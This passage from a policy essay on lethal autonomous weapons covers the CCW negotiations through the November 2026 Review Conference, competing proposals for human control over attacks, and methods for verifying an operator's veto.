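Critics reply that circumstances can change after the commander gives the order. A soldier may surrender a minute before the weapon arrives, or a family may drive into the area. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, but they can hardly learn this if nobody is watching.

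Suppose instead that the drone has a working link and an operator must approve each attack. If the operator recognises four out of five mistaken targets, the chance of hitting a civilian truck in planting season falls from 89% to about 34%. One truck full of pipes is enough to show a person that the software has a problem, whereas the drone would keep making the same mistake unless someone had foreseen it. If the operator calls off the mission after catching the first mistake, the chance falls further, to about 18%.

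These figures may overstate how much an operator reduces the risk. In the experiments on overtrust, people often deferred to the machine. If an operator caught only two mistakes in five, the risk would still be about 54%, even if the operator called off the mission at the first mistake caught. An enemy may also jam the link, forcing the commander to choose between launching without a later check and not launching.

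The critics are right that earlier control cannot fully replace judgement at the time of the attack, but how much this matters depends on the mission. A missile fired at warships in an empty stretch of sea will probably find what its commander expected, since little can change during a short flight and few other objects look like a warship. A search for trucks in farmland is far less predictable. The directive lets officials treat the two missions differently, but the word "appropriate" provides no test for doing so. The revised text could supply one by limiting the time between a person's last check of an area and an attack there, with a shorter limit where civilians are likely to be present.

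## The United Nations text on human control

The US directive applies only to American forces. In the CCW, states have tried to agree on rules for everyone, and much of the debate has been about the phrase "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and law, began circulating papers in 2013 that asked states to legally require such control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What makes human control over weapon systems “meaningful”?*, explain why many states took an interest. Diplomats could understand the phrase without technical knowledge, and it let them discuss what people must do without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. It was also vague enough for states that disagreed to support it.

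By 2018, all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had accepted that people should stay involved to some extent, but China called "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" rather general and asked for clarification. The experts' later drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version would have prohibited the use of weapons that operate without it. The December 2025 version from the CCW GGE on LAWS said only that such control "is needed" and listed measures that states "should" take.

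Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* notes that the chair also moved the phrase from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This made it look more like a new rule, which the United States and Russia say is unnecessary.

### The drafts and the adopted report

The experts had a mandate from 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, led 30 days of formal meetings over three years. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July and a revision of 3 September, the day before the group adopted the final report.

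In the table, the first row gives the July wording as the ICRC describes it, and the other rows follow the December text.

| Subject | Drafts before the final session | What changed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and reliability | The functions that identify, select and attack targets should be "adequately predictable and reliable" | Deleted, according to the Washington Post's anonymous sources |
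| Human review | A person assesses the legal obligations, especially the effects of selecting and attacking targets | Review before attacks on AI-selected targets deleted, according to the same sources |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Deleted, according to the same sources |
| Limits on use | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | The number of attacks was missing by 2 September |
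| Deactivation | People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself | Not among the reported deletions |

Limiting the number of attacks matters most for weapons that can fire repeatedly. In the invented missile exchange between two automated forces, a limit of eight missiles stopped the escalation, while a limit on area or target type would not have.

The "and/or" in the deactivation clause would have let a state use a weapon that nobody can call back, as long as a timer eventually disabled it. The clause on human review set no time for the person's assessment, so a commander could have made it before launch. Even the December draft therefore did not clearly require that anyone be able to veto an attack.

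A week after the adoption, In den Bosch summarised the result for the committee preparing the Review Conference, the meeting that would decide what to do with it. According to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the report requires that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects. He also spoke of "control and human judgment", as Türkiye had just before the adoption. That word order makes it less clear that the control has to be human.

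### The argument over predictability

*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026) records a public debate on 2 September about the draft, which then called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Pakistan's delegate explained why it needed all four. To judge beforehand whether an attack will be lawful, a commander must be able to anticipate what the weapon will do, and the weapon must then consistently behave that way. After an attack, investigators must be able to trace and explain what happened in order to hold anyone accountable.

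Russia had said earlier in the session it did not know exactly what these concepts meant or how anyone would apply them, though it offered to help define them. The United Arab Emirates also said the group had no agreed definitions. The United States objected that humanitarian law contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, and proposed that states test weapons for reliability instead.

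Türkiye had a narrower objection to the chair's suggestion to drop the word "adequately". It pointed out that the text, read literally, would then demand a guarantee that nobody can give for a complex system. This seems right, since even KataGo's developers could not guarantee how it would play against a new opponent. But restoring the word would have met the objection. The American argument is harder to answer within a text that only restates existing law. It also gives treaty supporters a good reason to want new law, because a duty to understand a weapon before using it would fill a gap.

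On 3 September the chair kept the disputed concepts and added explanations. He also removed a paragraph against making, acquiring or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, because some states thought its wording belonged in a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, South Korea, France and Canada were ready to accept the revised text. Switzerland and Austria called it the minimum they needed to move forward.

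### What US and Russian diplomats reportedly removed

On 26 September the Washington Post reported that US and Russian diplomats had led an effort to weaken the text in the last 15 hours of the talks. The account rests on three anonymous sources and, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), on documents the newspaper reviewed. According to Yu, the two countries each brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations. They rewrote passages so quickly that smaller delegations struggled to respond. The US State Department, the Russian foreign ministry and the UN did not answer the newspaper's questions.

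Public records support part of this account. The United States and Russia both objected openly to the predictability clause on 2 September, and it was still in the draft the next day. Austria later told the preparatory committee that "a few delegations" had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs were gone. Austria did not name the delegations, so the claim that the United States and Russia led the effort depends on the Post's reporting.

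Holding the meeting in private is weaker evidence of impropriety, because the chair had openly scheduled informal evening meetings for states throughout the week, and diplomats often bargain more freely without an audience. The sources may also have belonged to delegations that lost the argument, but their list of deletions could still be accurate.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the group's report did not fully reflect its progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

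### The Review Conference of November 2026

The UN General Assembly had called on the CCW's members to complete the text "with a view to future negotiations". By 4 September, 76 states, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, had backed negotiations based on the experts' text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). These states were referring to versions of the text from before the last-minute changes.

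The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the conference's first day, Monday 16 November. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the main proposal began as a plan to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority supported it. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which mark wording that states still dispute.

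At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text on the screen still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by 3:30 both were gone. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

The conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that they will draft the text first and then recommend whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

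The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, defended this as a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one, since the experts are now supposed to write an instrument and not just elements of one. But Russia and the United States can each block a binding result, and two more years of work could end in another voluntary text.

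Løvold concludes that states serious about legal rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW. That route avoids the veto, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons without these three would not bind some of the countries most likely to build such weapons, though it might still discourage sales and make using them more embarrassing.

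### Why states disagree

Russia told the preparatory committee that humanitarian law already fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. In its view, autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to choose its own methods. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and many of its objections in September were to sentences it thought misstated the law or exceeded the group's mandate. FIIA's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026) explains these positions less by law than by great powers' desire to avoid restrictions while they compete for strategic technology.

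Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. Austria warned that without common rules, countries would interpret the law in many ways, and said that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the outstanding issues. In den Bosch told Reuters that humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals, which some governments think leaves gaps in accountability when a machine selects the target.

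Both sides are partly right about existing law. It already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so a treaty that only repeated this would add little. But it has no specific rule on how recently someone must have checked an area before a weapon searches it, or on whether an operator must be able to stop the attack. The cases in Ukraine and the invented truck search depended on these questions, and commanders in different armies could answer them very differently in good faith.

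Several countries don't fit clearly into either camp. China welcomed the report and said it supports developing rules within the CCW by consensus, which would allow a treaty but doesn't commit China to one. Britain also wants to keep the work in the CCW, with more legal, military and technical expertise. India voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and has argued for leaving the subject to the CCW.

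Türkiye joined the consensus in September but opposes using the text as a step towards a binding treaty. It also does not want measures against bias in AI to discourage developing models that can withstand jamming. Ukraine has reason to share that worry because its drones face Russian jamming every day. A treaty that Ukraine joined and Russia refused would also restrict only one side of the war.

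### The Red Cross proposal

Besides unpredictable autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants to prohibit those that target people, including any that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger.

The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an anti-personnel weapon of this kind would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing. Such a weapon would have to recognise civilians, wounded soldiers and soldiers trying to surrender. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt these weapons and that armed groups or criminals would acquire them.

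All other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. To explain why, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus, which, unlike a tank, can change status. The bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be back in civilian service when the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts contained a restriction of this type, but it was gone by July. Since 2021 the ICRC has also recommended limits on duration, area and scale, use only where there are no civilians, and supervision by people who can intervene.

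### Strict control with listed exceptions

Amoroso and Tamburrini begin with the person's role instead of the target. They think a single formula for every weapon will be either too loose or too strict. Under their rule, a person must choose the target unless states have agreed on an exception, and each exception depends on the weapon's mission, where it operates and how it works. They adapt five levels of control from Noel Sharkey's work.

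| Level | Division of work | When the scheme allows it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Planned strikes on known targets, or places where a person has confirmed there are no civilians |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can veto | Defence of sites or vehicles with people in them |
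| 5 | Software attacks with no further human involvement | Never |

Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as loitering, swarming or learned decision-making, are reasons to require more human control. The scheme is meant partly to reassure states that own defensive guns such as Phalanx, since a rule without exceptions would prohibit the automatic modes their ships depend on.

### A ship and a town

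Both proposals would allow a warship's automatic missile defence in most circumstances, because incoming missiles are military by nature, there are usually few civilians on the open sea, and the crew can supervise. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, the ship qualifies for level 4, which gives an operator a veto. That classification doesn't show whether the operator has time to use it. In the invented attack with four missiles and a safety margin, an operator had 2.1 seconds for each decision, which is hardly enough to find and correct a mistake, so the veto may mean little.

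Neither proposal solves the problem of misidentification. Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a target the ICRC's rule would have allowed. The rule limits what users may tell a weapon to attack, but a sensor can still put the wrong object in the permitted category.

Suppose a drone searches a town. If it looks for armed people, the ICRC would ban it outright. If it looks for tanks, its targets are of a permitted type, but the presence of civilians would still rule out its use. A pickup truck carrying fighters would not be a permitted type of target, because it is military only while they use it, and the presence of civilians would again rule out the drone's use. The ICRC's restriction would also have barred the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia from seeking out propane tanks.

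Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow the drone to search the town if its software only suggested targets and an operator chose among them. This would permit some attacks that the ICRC does not want autonomous weapons to carry out, although a drone that waits for a person to choose is arguably no longer acting as an autonomous weapon. The direct drawback of requiring a person's decision during the attack is that the drone would have to hold its fire if jamming cut the link.

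The two proposals differ more clearly over a Harpy-like drone that hunts for military radars in an empty desert. If a crew could watch it and call it off, the ICRC's restrictions would probably allow it to attack by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require someone to approve each attack on a radar, even after a person had confirmed that no civilians were there. This extra approval seems to add little protection in the desert, but in the town it could prevent a serious mistake if the operator had evidence besides the software's label.

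The ICRC's categories would also be simpler to negotiate. Under the other scheme, states would have to agree on every exception, and each would want its own weapons exempted. That scheme would be more flexible, though, since states could add an exception for a new defensive system without weakening the general rule.

### Could anyone verify a human veto?

Amoroso and Tamburrini want a treaty to include verification, but a veto is much harder to check than a stock of missiles. It depends mostly on software and on what people do at a console, and an army could change either after the inspectors leave.

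Inspecting a weapon's hardware can only partly establish whether a human can veto its attack. If a drone has no antenna, cable or other means of receiving commands, nobody can veto its attack after launch. An antenna does not prove that someone can, because the software may ignore the operator or switch to automatic mode when the signal fails. A demonstration would show that the veto works on the day of the test, but not how it would be used in combat.

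Watching a weapon from outside is not much better. If a battery repeatedly fires a tenth of a second after a target appears, an observer can be fairly sure that nobody approved the individual shots. But a system with a human veto also fires without waiting for approval, so unless someone uses the veto, its attacks look the same as those of a system without one.

Records are more promising. Altmann and Sauer suggest secure recorders, which could store when the target appeared on the operator's screen, what the screen showed, whether the link worked and when the weapon fired. An army could make later tampering detectable by giving a neutral body a digital fingerprint of each record on the day of the attack. This short code, calculated from the file, reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match the file if someone changed it.

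Inspectors could check a random sample of the records instead of reading every one. If an army carried out 1,000 attacks, and the operator had no working veto in 20 of them, inspectors who chose 50 records at random would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 20. With 150 records, the chance would rise to 96%. The army could defeat this method by leaving those 20 attacks out of the records, so inspectors would also have to compare the number of records with the number of weapons used, perhaps through serial numbers on the wreckage.

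Even complete records would not show whether an operator was paying attention. Inspectors could test this during exercises by adding some wrong targets to the system and counting how many the crew stopped. If a crew stopped none of them, its power to veto would not be providing a real check. An army could send its best crew to the exercise, so the test would work better if inspectors chose the crew.

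Secrecy is the main political obstacle. On 4 September, Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. Recorders would mostly avoid that problem, since inspectors need times and commands more than code. But an enemy could use the same records to learn how quickly a crew reacts and which targets it prefers. States might agree to release the records only after a long delay, or only when someone alleges an unlawful attack.

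A rule can still be useful without inspectors. The CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has none, and such weapons have not become common. However, doctors can recognise an eye injury from a laser, while the damage from an attack does not show whether an operator could have stopped it.
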